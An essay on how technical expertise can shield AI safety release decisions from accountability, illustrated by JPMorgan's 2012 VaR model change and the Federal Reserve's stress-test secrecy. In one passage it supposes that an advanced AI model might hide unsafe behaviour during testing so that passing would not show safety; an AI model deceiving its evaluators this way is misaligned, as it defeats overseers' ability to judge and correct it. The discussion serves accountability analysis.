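# Technical expertise as a barrier to accountability in AI safety decisions

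## What accountability requires and how expertise can prevent it

Companies that build AI systems have to decide whether each new model is safe enough to release, and the people who decide usually know far more about the model than anyone who might object. Their expertise makes sound decisions possible, but it can also protect unsound ones from challenge, because outsiders may have no way to tell the difference. Banks, hospitals and nuclear regulators faced the same problem long before AI companies did.

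Suppose a company tests a new model and concludes that the risk of a catastrophe is "very low", as Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has concluded about its own models. A member of parliament might ask which tests the company ran, what result would have changed its conclusion, how low "very low" is, and who decided that this was low enough. The company may answer fully, answer in part, or suggest that she leave the matter to experts.

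### What it takes to hold someone to account

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, audit office, professional body or journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

This narrow definition excludes much of what people loosely call accountability. Putting documents on a website doesn't qualify, because no particular forum has to scrutinise them. Consulting the public before a decision doesn't qualify either, because it involves no justification, judgement or consequences. The obligation to explain can be informal or even self-imposed, as in Bovens's example of voluntary audits, but an actor who feels free to say anything or nothing isn't giving an account. Consequences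 can also be informal, such as a ruined reputation or a veto. They can come from somebody other than the forum, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament puts pressure on the minister. But they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only passing on information.

Specialised knowledge can obstruct accountability at every step. The company can discharge its duty to explain with a document that hardly anyone outside the industry can follow. The member of parliament can ask questions, but she doesn't know which test was weak, so she asks about another. She needs an adviser to judge the answers, and the adviser may have worked for the company or hope to work there. Consequences are also hard to impose, because a forum that doubts its own judgement will hesitate to punish anyone. A year without a catastrophe gives the forum little evidence about the risk, since everybody would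 expect such a year whether the true risk was one in a thousand or one in a million.

It may also be unclear who should answer. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022) applies Bovens's definition to machine learning and finds the old "problem of many hands" there. So many people contribute to a system that outsiders struggle to say who is responsible for what it does.

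### Four ways to insulate a decision

A decision is insulated when outsiders cannot effectively challenge it. This can happen in four ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The simplest barrier to accountability is that outsiders cannot see the evidence. The company holds the test results and may have good reasons to keep them private. A detailed account of how a model could help someone make a weapon is dangerous, and the rest could help competitors. But secrecy also means that few people check the work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of keeping an AI system's aims compatible with human values. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external adversarial test of its main claim. This was a small pilot that Navaie coded alone, and the true share of papers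 citing such a check could be as high as 28%. It also covered research papers, so it is only indirect evidence of how well companies' own release decisions are checked.

Evidence can also be public but impossible for outsiders to understand, in which case publishing more of it does little good by itself. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues in *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024) that public disclosures about the AI systems governments use are often too long and complex to be effective unless civil society groups digest them for everyone else.

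Experts can also tell outsiders that they have no standing to ask questions. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to distinguish science from everything else, and so to define who deserves to be heard. He noticed that scientists draw the boundary differently depending on their rival. John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist, stressed the practical usefulness of science when the rival was religion, and its theoretical purity when the rival was engineering. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that standards bodies and professional communities in AI settle questions about fairness and accountability among themselves, and leave out many of the people with a stake in the answer because entry usually depends on qualifications or narrow expertise. Some boundary is surely necessary, because many objections to technical work are confused. But credentials are a rough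 test of who has something useful to say, as the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have shown in distinguishing kinds of expertise.

Finally, experts can prevent accountability by presenting a value judgement as a technical finding, which is the hardest of these ways to spot. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should want much more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. Heather Douglas, who has done much to revive it, holds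 that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error when setting the burden of proof.

How small the risk must be to justify releasing a model depends on a value judgement about how much worse a catastrophe would be than a delay. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* the loss if the company releases a dangerous model, and *D* the loss if it holds back a safe one. Releasing the model has the lower expected loss only if *pH* is less than (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently if *p* is below *D*/(*D* + *H*). If the catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as the delay, *p* has to be below about one in a thousand, and if it would be a million times as bad, below about one in a million.

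Suppose the company's safety team and a critic agree that *p* is one in ten thousand. A team that thinks the catastrophe would be a thousand times worse than the delay will call this risk very low and release the model. A critic who thinks it would be a million times worse will call the same risk a hundred times too high. More testing won't settle the argument, since they already agree on *p*. The team may know more about how large the harm would be, but training in machine learning gives it no special authority on how to weigh that harm against the benefits of an earlier release.

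One reply is that scientists should just report the probability and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner answered that reporting a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and somebody still has to decide that the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. Some philosophers think this doesn't follow, because a person can hold a degree of belief without accepting any further hypothesis about it. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* grants that these critics had a point, but gives a new argument for Rudner's conclusion that applies to scientists who advise policy makers.

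Whoever is right about that, reporting the probability would help the member of parliament. If the company gave her a number with an honest range, she could apply her own view of how bad a catastrophe would be. If it tells her only that the risk is "very low", she gets the team's estimate already mixed with the team's values. Rudner recommended that scientists be precise about the value judgements they make. He wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before the first atomic detonation, that no uncontrollable chain reaction would follow, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

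### Why deferring to experts is often right

Outsiders still have good reason to defer to experts' judgement over their own. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) makes one of the strongest cases for deference. Everybody believes a great many things without holding the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Hardwig argues that such a belief can still be rational if the believer has good reasons to think that somebody else has good reasons for it. This is true even if the layperson could never carry out the inquiry or assess its merits, and perhaps couldn't understand it. People who insist on thinking everything through for themselves end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

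Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. If coauthors have to take each other's word, a member of parliament will probably have to take it too.

On Hardwig's argument, a layperson may raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is a good one. Hardwig accepts the uncomfortable consequence that the layperson must sometimes concede that an objection is bad even though it still looks good to him. On this view, a member of parliament who hears "very low" from competent people should believe it by default.

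Hardwig allows an exception. A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is acting in bad faith, is covering for colleagues or is giving in to pressure from the field. These suspicions matter more for laypeople than for fellow experts, who can test the argument and will discover the bias. A company that assesses the safety of a product it wants to sell clearly has an interest in the outcome, so the exception may apply. The case for deference also covers only matters on which experts can have evidence. It supports believing the team's estimate of *p*, but not adopting the team's view of how much danger is acceptable.

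Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful about what a layperson can work out unaided. He imagines a novice who faces two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence that could help her choose between them:

- The arguments they give. She may be unable to check the premises, but she can notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves objections unanswered. (A smooth delivery proves little, since coaching can produce it.)
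- Whether other experts agree with them.
- What other experts think of their competence, including the credentials they hold.
- Their interests and biases. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions and only 5% of those with drug company sponsors did.
- Their track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best guide. A novice can't predict an eclipse, but on the day she can look up and see who was right.

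Agreement among experts can count for less than it seems to. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis and expert Y then agrees. In Bayesian terms, Y's agreement should raise a novice's confidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If Y would follow X equally readily in both cases, Y's opinion adds nothing, and neither would the opinions of a thousand more such followers. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that this principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Even so, a sensible novice would want to know whether Y ran her own tests or just read X's report.

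The member of parliament can use some of this list. She can easily find out about the experts' interests. She can also learn something from their credentials and agreement, though less if they share employers, training and methods. But Goldman's novice has two experts to compare, and the member of parliament may have only one, because nobody outside the company has seen the evidence. An outside reviewer with real access to it would therefore be useful to her even if she couldn't follow the review in detail, because she could at least watch two informed parties argue.

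### Can anyone be an expert on a catastrophe that has never happened?

Track records also matter because experts learn from them. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, and Klein had spent much of his studying the successes of people like fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues, and long practice with quick, clear feedback.

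Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did. Long-term political forecasting meets neither, and in Philip Tetlock's study, highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions are met. Expertise is also uneven across tasks within a single profession. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard figures such as accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud.

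AI safety work looks patchy in this way. A safety team learns quickly whether a trick gets a model past its safeguards or whether the model can finish a given task, and an experienced tester's hunches about such things are probably valuable. But the team has no past cases to learn from when judging whether a model would cause a catastrophe, and, as Navaie points out, nobody can ethically test a system to failure when the failure might be a civilisation-scale disaster.

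The feedback that does arrive may even mislead. An advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during a test, in which case passing would not show that it is safe. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments in which people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

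Intuitions about rare AI catastrophes thus seem to fail both conditions. This weakens one answer to the member of parliament, that experienced people have looked at the model and feel confident. The company's finding can still be worth something, because the conditions apply to intuition and a company can also offer an explicit argument that other people check step by step. Somebody still has to judge whether that argument covers every way things could go wrong. The outsider's hunches deserve no more trust, since they fail the same conditions with less knowledge behind them. Tetlock's newspaper readers did only about as well as the experts.

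### Who decides, and what to ask

AI companies' safety teams and the executives they advise make most decisions about the safety of AI models. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test some models and review some of the companies' arguments, usually on terms the company has agreed to. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own tests, and some regulators have legal powers over developers. The same organisation can be a forum in one relationship and an actor in another. For example, an evaluator that questions a company may also have to explain its verdict to the public, which knows less than either of them.

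Four questions help to establish whether anyone could really hold the experts to account in a given case:

1. What did the experts claim, and did the claim include a judgement about how much risk is acceptable?
2. Who could question it, and did the experts have to answer?
3. What could the questioners see, and could they make sense of it?
4. What could they change if the answers were bad?

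## JPMorgan's risk model and the trading loss of 2012

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, lost about $6.2 billion on one portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to default. Early that year, while the portfolio was exceeding the bank's risk limits, staff changed the formula that measured its risk. Measured risk fell by half and the breach ended, although the positions had not shrunk. The loss is unusually well documented because a Senate subcommittee with subpoena powers and a task force of the bank's managers both published long reports in early 2013.

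### Value-at-risk

The formula estimated value-at-risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. If a bank reports a one-day 95% VaR of $165 million, it expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty.

If a portfolio is worth $20 billion and its daily returns have a standard deviation, or volatility, of 0.5%, one standard deviation is $100 million. If the returns follow a normal distribution centred on zero, they will be more than 1.645 standard deviations below zero on 5% of days, so the VaR is 1.645 × $100 million, or about $165 million.

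Analysts estimate the volatility from past prices, and they have to choose how many years to use, how much weight to give recent months, and how far to assume a gain on one position will offset a loss on another. If they switch to a method that puts volatility at 0.25%, the bank's VaR drops to about $82 million even though its positions haven't changed.

Banks set limits in terms of VaR. If the limit is $165 million, the new method lets traders double the portfolio to $40 billion without exceeding it. The bank's directors are supposed to decide how much it is willing to lose, but an analyst's choice of method allowed twice the risk without their voting on it.

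VaR also doesn't measure how large losses are on the days that exceed it. Two portfolios can both have a VaR of $165 million even if one would lose $200 million on its worst day and the other would lose $5 billion.

### Why supervisors relied on the banks' mathematics

Bank supervisors require banks to hold capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The international standards for this are the Basel rules, which central banks and supervisors negotiate and national authorities put into law. A 1996 amendment let banks use their own VaR models to calculate the capital for their trading risks, subject to supervisors' approval. There was a decent argument for this, since a standard formula would treat very different portfolios alike, while each bank knew its own positions and employed people who could model them.

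The amendment used a stricter measure, the ten-day 99% VaR, and required capital of at least three times that amount. For the $20 billion portfolio, the one-day 99% VaR is 2.326 × $100 million, or $233 million. Multiplying by the square root of ten gives a ten-day VaR of about $736 million, and tripling that gives a capital requirement of $2.2 billion. An analyst who halves the volatility estimate therefore frees $1.1 billion of capital, which gives the bank an obvious reason to prefer the lower estimate.

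Supervisors could check a bank's model by counting "exceptions", the days on which losses exceeded the VaR. People judging AI catastrophes have no such check. A sound 99% model should produce two or three exceptions in a year of 250 trading days, whereas a model that understates volatility by half should produce about 30. Five or more raise the bank's capital multiplier. In 2025, JPMorgan had to hold billions of dollars more in capital after a turbulent quarter produced the most exceptions since 2021, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. But the check works only after losses have started, and in 2012 it applied to a bank's trading as a whole, so steady results at other desks could mask volatile results at one.

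### The portfolio and its limits

The losses arose in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested about $350 billion of deposits the bank had not lent out. The CIO's Synthetic Credit Portfolio was supposed to protect the bank against a wave of defaults. Its best-known trader, Bruno Iksil, took positions so large that rivals called him the London Whale.

In late 2011, managers told the office to reduce the capital tied up in the portfolio. Selling positions would have been expensive, so the traders mostly bought new ones meant to offset the old. According to the Senate investigators, the portfolio's face value tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

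In mid-January 2012 the CIO exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. He was told in the email requesting his approval that a new model was coming and would cut the CIO's VaR by 44%.

The new model took effect in late January, and the CIO's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. The office continued to breach other limits. One capped the portfolio's sensitivity to small changes in the price of credit, and by mid-April the traders had exceeded it by more than 1,000%. Senate investigators counted over 330 breaches of the office's limits and warning thresholds in the first four months of the year.

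### How the model got through review

JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which was separate from the trading desk, had to approve any new VaR model. The task force's account of that review is the most useful part of its report.

The man who built the model, a mathematician in the London office, had never built a VaR model before, and he reported to a trader whose portfolio it would measure. The model ran on several spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next by hand. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* reproduces a passage of the task force's report in which the trader emails him a week before the approval, urging him to keep up the pressure on the reviewers. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result and may have been more willing to overlook the flaws they could see.

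The reviewers noticed the manual spreadsheets but approved the model on the understanding that the CIO would automate them later, which it never did. They also did not compare the new model's results with the old model's, a test that even an outsider would have suggested, because they reasoned that the new model was more sophisticated and so should be more accurate.

The bank found a worse problem that spring, after the losses had prompted a closer look. To measure volatility, the spreadsheet needed the relative daily change in certain rates. The modeller meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the formula divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 1.00% to 1.10%, dividing the change of 0.10 by the average, 1.05, gives 9.5%, while dividing it by the sum, 2.10, gives 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the mistake halved every relative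 change the formula calculated.

JPMorgan's task force found that the spreadsheet error lowered the VaR, but it could not establish how much of the fall from $132 million to $66 million the error caused. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), which treats the case as a lesson in the dangers of spreadsheets, repeats the finding that the error lowered the VaR. The task force didn't know when the error was introduced or whether it affected every instrument, and the bank had expected a large drop from the change of method alone. The old model may have been too cautious, as the CIO's staff believed, but an outsider could not have told whether the new model was an improvement or just produced a convenient result.

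Investors learned none of this at the time. On 13 April the bank reported an average VaR of $67 million for the CIO in the first quarter, without mentioning the new model. On 10 May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* notes a concern that the bank's reporting of the change may not have adequately disclosed its risks. By the following spring JPMorgan was using at least its fourth VaR model for the portfolio since January 2012, according to a news report reproduced in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*.

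### More than a hundred examiners

Large American banks have supervisors who work on site all year, and some people would like AI companies to have them too. The head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main supervisor of JPMorgan's national bank, told Congress in June 2012 that the agency had about 65 examiners there. *The New York Times* reported that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had about 40 more, and that neither agency had stationed anyone in the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO).

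In its reports to the OCC, the bank disclosed the January breaches and mentioned a new model that would sharply reduce VaR. The Senate investigators found that nobody at the agency asked about it. Even without understanding credit derivatives, an examiner could have asked why a unit in breach of its limit was getting a new way to measure compliance, or requested the old and new figures side by side. I suspect that the routine nature of the reports and the bank's fine reputation for risk management deterred questions as much as the mathematics did.

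The OCC had already told the CIO in December 2010 to document its investment decisions better. According to an OCC account published by the Senate investigators, Ina Drew, who ran the office, spent 45 minutes sternly disputing this with an examiner. She told him that senior management, including Dimon, fully understood the decisions and that there was little need for more limits, controls or reports. She gave no evidence that the controls worked, and the OCC did not follow up.

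When newspapers wrote about the Whale in April 2012, the OCC questioned the bank again. The bank described the portfolio as a hedge and gave figures that understated the portfolio's problems, and for a while the agency considered the matter closed. During this period JPMorgan's finance chief, Douglas Braunstein, told analysts that the positions were "fully transparent to the regulators". Investors were reassured by the presence of examiners who were relying on what the bank told them.

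The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2014) reviewed the other team, at the New York Fed. Staff there had identified risks in the CIO several years earlier and planned examinations of it, but never carried them out. The inspector general could not say whether those examinations would have uncovered the specific failures behind the loss.

### Were the models to blame?

JPMorgan's managers blamed the loss more on people than on mathematics. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the office's "judgment, execution and escalation" poor and conceded that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio. This account suited the bank's leaders in some ways, since it placed most of the fault several levels below them. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, called the final report an inside job and pointed out that its view of Dimon matched his own. Still,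 the task force found that Dimon could have better tested what he was told, and the magazine CFO reported that the board halved his pay for 2012.

The Senate's evidence supports the managers' account better than one might expect. The old VaR model and the limit on sensitivity to credit prices had both picked up the growing risk in January. In late February another of the bank's models, the Comprehensive Risk Measure, estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a very bad year. The CIO's chief market risk officer wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The actual loss was $6.2 billion, though the match is partly luck, since the measure describes an extreme case and doesn't forecast a result.

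A rough calculation shows how badly the bank's risk measures disagreed. The average VaR of $67 million implies a standard deviation of about $41 million a day, or about $640 million over 250 trading days. The Comprehensive Risk Measure estimated the loss in the worst year in a thousand, which for a normal distribution lies 3.09 standard deviations out. Based on the VaR, that loss would be about $2 billion, less than a third of what the Comprehensive Risk Measure showed. Some gap is natural, because the Comprehensive Risk Measure also covered risks such as defaults. But anyone who had seen both numbers would have had good reason to ask why they were so far apart, and the OCC's examiners could have requested them.

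So the bank had usable warnings, and better mathematics alone would not have saved it. But the managers' account falls short because it treats the failure of management as separate from the models. The Senate investigators found that traders, risk staff and analysts at the CIO responded to warnings by attacking the accuracy of the measures and proposing changes that would produce lower numbers. They said that the VaR model was too conservative, the sensitivity limit was out of date, and the $6.3 billion was garbage. Nobody there answered a warning by saying that they had decided to take more risk. Poor incentives gave the staff a reason to make these technical claims. Each claim might have been true, and a manager or examiner without the staff's expertise would have found it hard to reject.

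### Effective challenge

In April 2011, nine months before the new model, the Federal Reserve and the OCC had already described a remedy in their guidance on model risk, known to bankers as SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. Under the guidance, challengers need an incentive to criticise, which depends on their separation from the model's developers, on how the bank pays them and on its culture. They also need the competence to understand the model, and influence, which comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and the support of senior managers.

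JPMorgan's Model Review Group met these conditions on paper. It was separate from the traders, employed specialists and could withhold approval. But it had little reason to use that power. Dimon's temporary limit was about to expire, so a delay would have put the bank back in breach, and the reviewers were unlikely to get credit for that. Their competence didn't help much either once they had decided that a comparison with the old model was unnecessary. They used their influence to obtain a promise of later repairs, which nobody enforced.

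The guidance also relied on the bank to judge whether it was challenging its own models effectively. Supervisors could check, but the OCC examined the bank's model controls closely only after the loss. Once the loss was public and anyone could see its size, the OCC ordered JPMorgan in January 2013 to improve those controls, and American and British authorities fined the bank $920 million that September.

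Properly challenging the risk model in January might not have prevented the loss. The traders ignored other limits for months, and might have ignored an accurate VaR too. But the bank would then have had to keep raising its VaR limit openly, with Dimon signing each increase, and he would have found it harder to say later that he had relied on what he was told.

### The guidance in force in 2026

SR 11-7 is no longer in force. Orrick's client note *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists it among four documents that the agencies withdrew on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued its replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and lets each bank fit its controls to its own risks.

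The new text keeps effective challenge but changes its conditions. Challengers now need expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the standing and influence to bring about changes. Independence has replaced incentive, which looks like a loss, because JPMorgan's reviewers were independent of the trading desk and their problem was that they had little to gain by saying no. The new text mentions misaligned incentives between developers and validators, but only as a conflict of interest for banks to manage.

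The agencies also state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with the guidance. Rules from 2021 already barred examiners from treating guidance as binding, and the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. But an examiner who sees a weak review now has fewer grounds for criticising it. In the guidance's favour, a longer list of procedures might have achieved little at JPMorgan, where the reviewers had a procedure and followed much of it.

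The new guidance excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic from its definition of a model. JPMorgan's 2012 VaR model would still qualify because it applied statistical theory, but its most embarrassing mistake was in arithmetic of that kind. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to work out suitable controls for those themselves.

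## The Federal Reserve's unpublished stress-test models

JPMorgan's supervisors relied on the bank's own risk models, but the Federal Reserve (the Fed) built its own models for its annual stress test, and the banks complained that they couldn't check them. The test estimates how much capital each large bank would lose in a severe recession, which determines part of the capital the bank must hold. For years the Fed published the recession scenario and the results, but not the full equations connecting them. It released the equations in October 2025, after the banks' trade associations had sued.

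### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

Congress required the test in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the financial crisis. Each year the Fed writes a scenario with 28 economic variables. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by about 30% and commercial property prices fell by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

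The Fed then feeds the scenario and detailed data on each bank into 21 component models, which it describes in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). For most types of loan, the projected loss is the probability of default, times the share of the debt the bank fails to recover, times the amount owed. If 5% of $100 billion in loans default and the bank recovers 60% of what those borrowers owe, it loses $2 billion. Other models project trading losses and revenue. The projections cover nine quarters and assume that each bank's balance sheet stays the same size, so a bank can't pass by cutting its lending.

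From these projections, the Fed calculates how the bank's capital ratio, which is its common equity divided by its risk-weighted assets, would change over time. It takes the fall from the starting ratio to the lowest point and adds four quarters of planned dividends. The sum, or 2.5% if that is higher, is the bank's stress capital buffer. The bank must hold this buffer on top of a 4.5% minimum, and the largest banks face a further surcharge.

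Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets. The table shows its buffer under two versions of the Fed's models, ignoring taxes and the surcharge.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting capital | $60bn (12.0%) | $60bn (12.0%) |
| Projected revenue, after expenses | $18bn | $18bn |
| Projected losses | $32bn | $35bn |
| Capital at the lowest point | $46bn (9.2%) | $43bn (8.6%) |
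| Fall in the ratio | 2.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Planned dividends | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Stress capital buffer | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Total requirement | 7.8% ($39bn) | 8.4% ($42bn) |

The bank has the same loans and goes through the same recession in both columns. It needs $3 billion more capital under version B only because the models predict about a tenth more losses.

The choice of recession scenario is partly a value judgement, since somebody has to decide how bad a slump the banks should be able to survive. The Fed published the scenario every year, but its unpublished models contain value judgements too. For example, if a bank's data on a portfolio are too poor to use, the Fed may assign the portfolio a loss rate as high as the 90th percentile of other banks' rates, which implies a judgement that underestimating losses is worse than overestimating them.

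### Why the Fed kept the models secret

The Fed's main worry was that banks would game the models if it published them. For example, two kinds of loan might each lose 8% in a real recession, while the Fed's models predict 8% for one and 4% for the other. A bank that knew this could move $10 billion from the first kind to the second and cut its projected losses by $400 million without becoming any safer.

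The Federal Reserve also worried that banks would converge on one view of risk. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, warned in 2013 of a "model monoculture". If every large bank replaced its own model with the Fed's, they would all make the same errors and might all buy the assets whose risks the model underestimated.

Examiners keep questions secret for a similar reason. A history exam samples a few topics to find out whether candidates know the whole course, and a candidate who had seen the questions would study only those. But exam boards commonly publish the syllabus, past papers and marking schemes, and hide only the coming questions. The Fed did nearly the reverse. It announced the recession each February, after the date of the balance sheets it would test, and kept most of the marking scheme to itself. (AI companies' worry about helping someone make a weapon doesn't apply to mortgage-default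 equations.)

Banks could not game a perfectly accurate stress-test model, because any asset for which it projected small losses really would be safe. The risk of gaming therefore depends on the models' errors. Publishing the models helps people find those errors, whether to correct or exploit them.

The evidence that banks game the tests gives limited support to the case for secrecy. The Fed's 2025 proposal cites research by Cornett and colleagues (2020) on "window dressing", in which banks temporarily reduce the risks a test penalises, and Bräuning and Fillat (2019), who found that banks that had done badly in the tests made their portfolios more like those of banks that had done well. Both studies cover years when the Fed withheld the full models, so secrecy evidently didn't stop either behaviour. A bank can learn a lot from the test date and other banks' results. Publishing the models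 might still make both behaviours worse.

Leitner and Williams (2023) show in a theoretical model that secrecy about stress tests may lead banks to avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing a test they don't understand.

There is better evidence for a third worry, that a published model becomes outdated. Frame and colleagues (2015) studied the public stress test of the federal agency that oversaw the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The agency did not update its model as the mortgage market changed, and the model badly underestimated defaults. The government had to take over both companies in September 2008. An agency can update a public model, but doing so takes longer if it must first publish the change and answer objections.

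### A binding number that banks could not check

Secrecy was easier to defend while the test was mainly a tool for supervisors. In 2020 the Fed began using the results to set banks' stress capital buffers, so an error in the models could force a bank to hold billions of dollars in extra capital. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before it binds anyone. The banks argued that the models worked like rules and should go through the same process.

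In 2019 the Fed began to publish the models' general structure, their key variables and the loss rates they would give for some hypothetical loan portfolios. A bank could also ask the Fed to reconsider its capital buffer, and Goldman Sachs did so successfully in 2024. But the Fed itself decided these challenges to its models, and the bank had to argue without seeing the models in full. The Fed also had internal validators, much as it expected banks to have people who could mount an "effective challenge" to their models. It still wasn't publishing the validators' findings when it asked, in the 2025 proposal, whether it should.

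Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had earlier led its bank supervision, suggested instead that the Fed stop basing the buffer on the test and return to standard buffers written into regulation, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2025). The Fed could then keep the test flexible and hard to predict, and banks would have less reason to complain that a secret formula had set their requirements. However, standard buffers would reflect differences between banks less closely, and the Fed had tied the buffer to the test to account for those differences.

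### The lawsuit and the new rules

On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek comment on its models, citing changes in administrative law. The associations sued the next day. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025) lists the American Bankers Association, the Bank Policy Institute and the Ohio Bankers League among them. The Fed and the associations later asked the court to pause the case while the Fed prepared its proposals. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, regretted that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. The court's power to impose consequences had got the Fed to explain itself without a ruling.

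In October 2025 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to propose the new system, and published the models' equations, variables, coefficients and limitations, and the alternatives it had considered. It also proposed publishing updated documentation every year and inviting comments on each year's scenario and on any "material" change to a model before using it. The staff memo, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025), by Aiken, Williams and colleagues, defines a change as material if it could move any one bank's projected ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or the average bank's by 0.1. For the bank in the table, 0.2 points is $1 billion, and switching from version A to version B would move its ratio by three times that threshold.

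The Fed also tried to limit gaming. It would test banks' balance sheets as of 30 September instead of 31 December, and release the draft scenario in mid-October, too late for banks to adjust those balance sheets. The new dates address window dressing, but they don't stop a bank from studying the models and gradually shifting its business towards whatever they underestimate. The Fed acknowledged this risk, as well as convergence and staleness, and concluded that the benefits of publishing justified the risks. Its comparison was qualitative and didn't estimate how much capital the banking system might lose through gaming.

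The new process soon delayed the calculation of new buffers. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised that year's scenario but kept the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. Barr (2026) dissented. He had predicted that public comment would make the tests "stagnate", and he considered the decision to keep the old buffers an example. He also objected that several of the Fed's earlier changes to the models had made the test less severe.

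The delay probably didn't leave banks with less capital. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported in June that the combined capital ratio of the 32 banks tested would fall from 12.8% to 11.2% under stress. This was the smallest decline since the buffer began, so new buffers might well have been lower. An equally long delay would be more worrying if the risks were growing.

The board approved the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6–1, as Campbell reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's two latest results when it sets the buffer. The Fed expects this to cut the year-to-year swings in requirements by about half. Averaging would have that effect if results varied independently, because the average changes by only half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years before. The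 drawback is that a bank whose risk suddenly increases will face only half of the resulting rise in its buffer in the first year.

### Who can use a published model?

When the Fed released the models, the banking associations said that "not just banks but all interested parties" could now review them, according to Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*. Anyone could download the documents and send a comment, but the banks were much better placed to do so.

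One reason is that banks have more to gain than advocacy groups from changing the models. If the bank in the table could persuade the Fed to change a coefficient and lower its buffer by 0.2 percentage points, it would free $1 billion of capital, enough to justify hiring many statisticians. An advocacy group that argued for the opposite change would gain nothing for itself, and the benefit of a safer banking system would be spread over the whole population.

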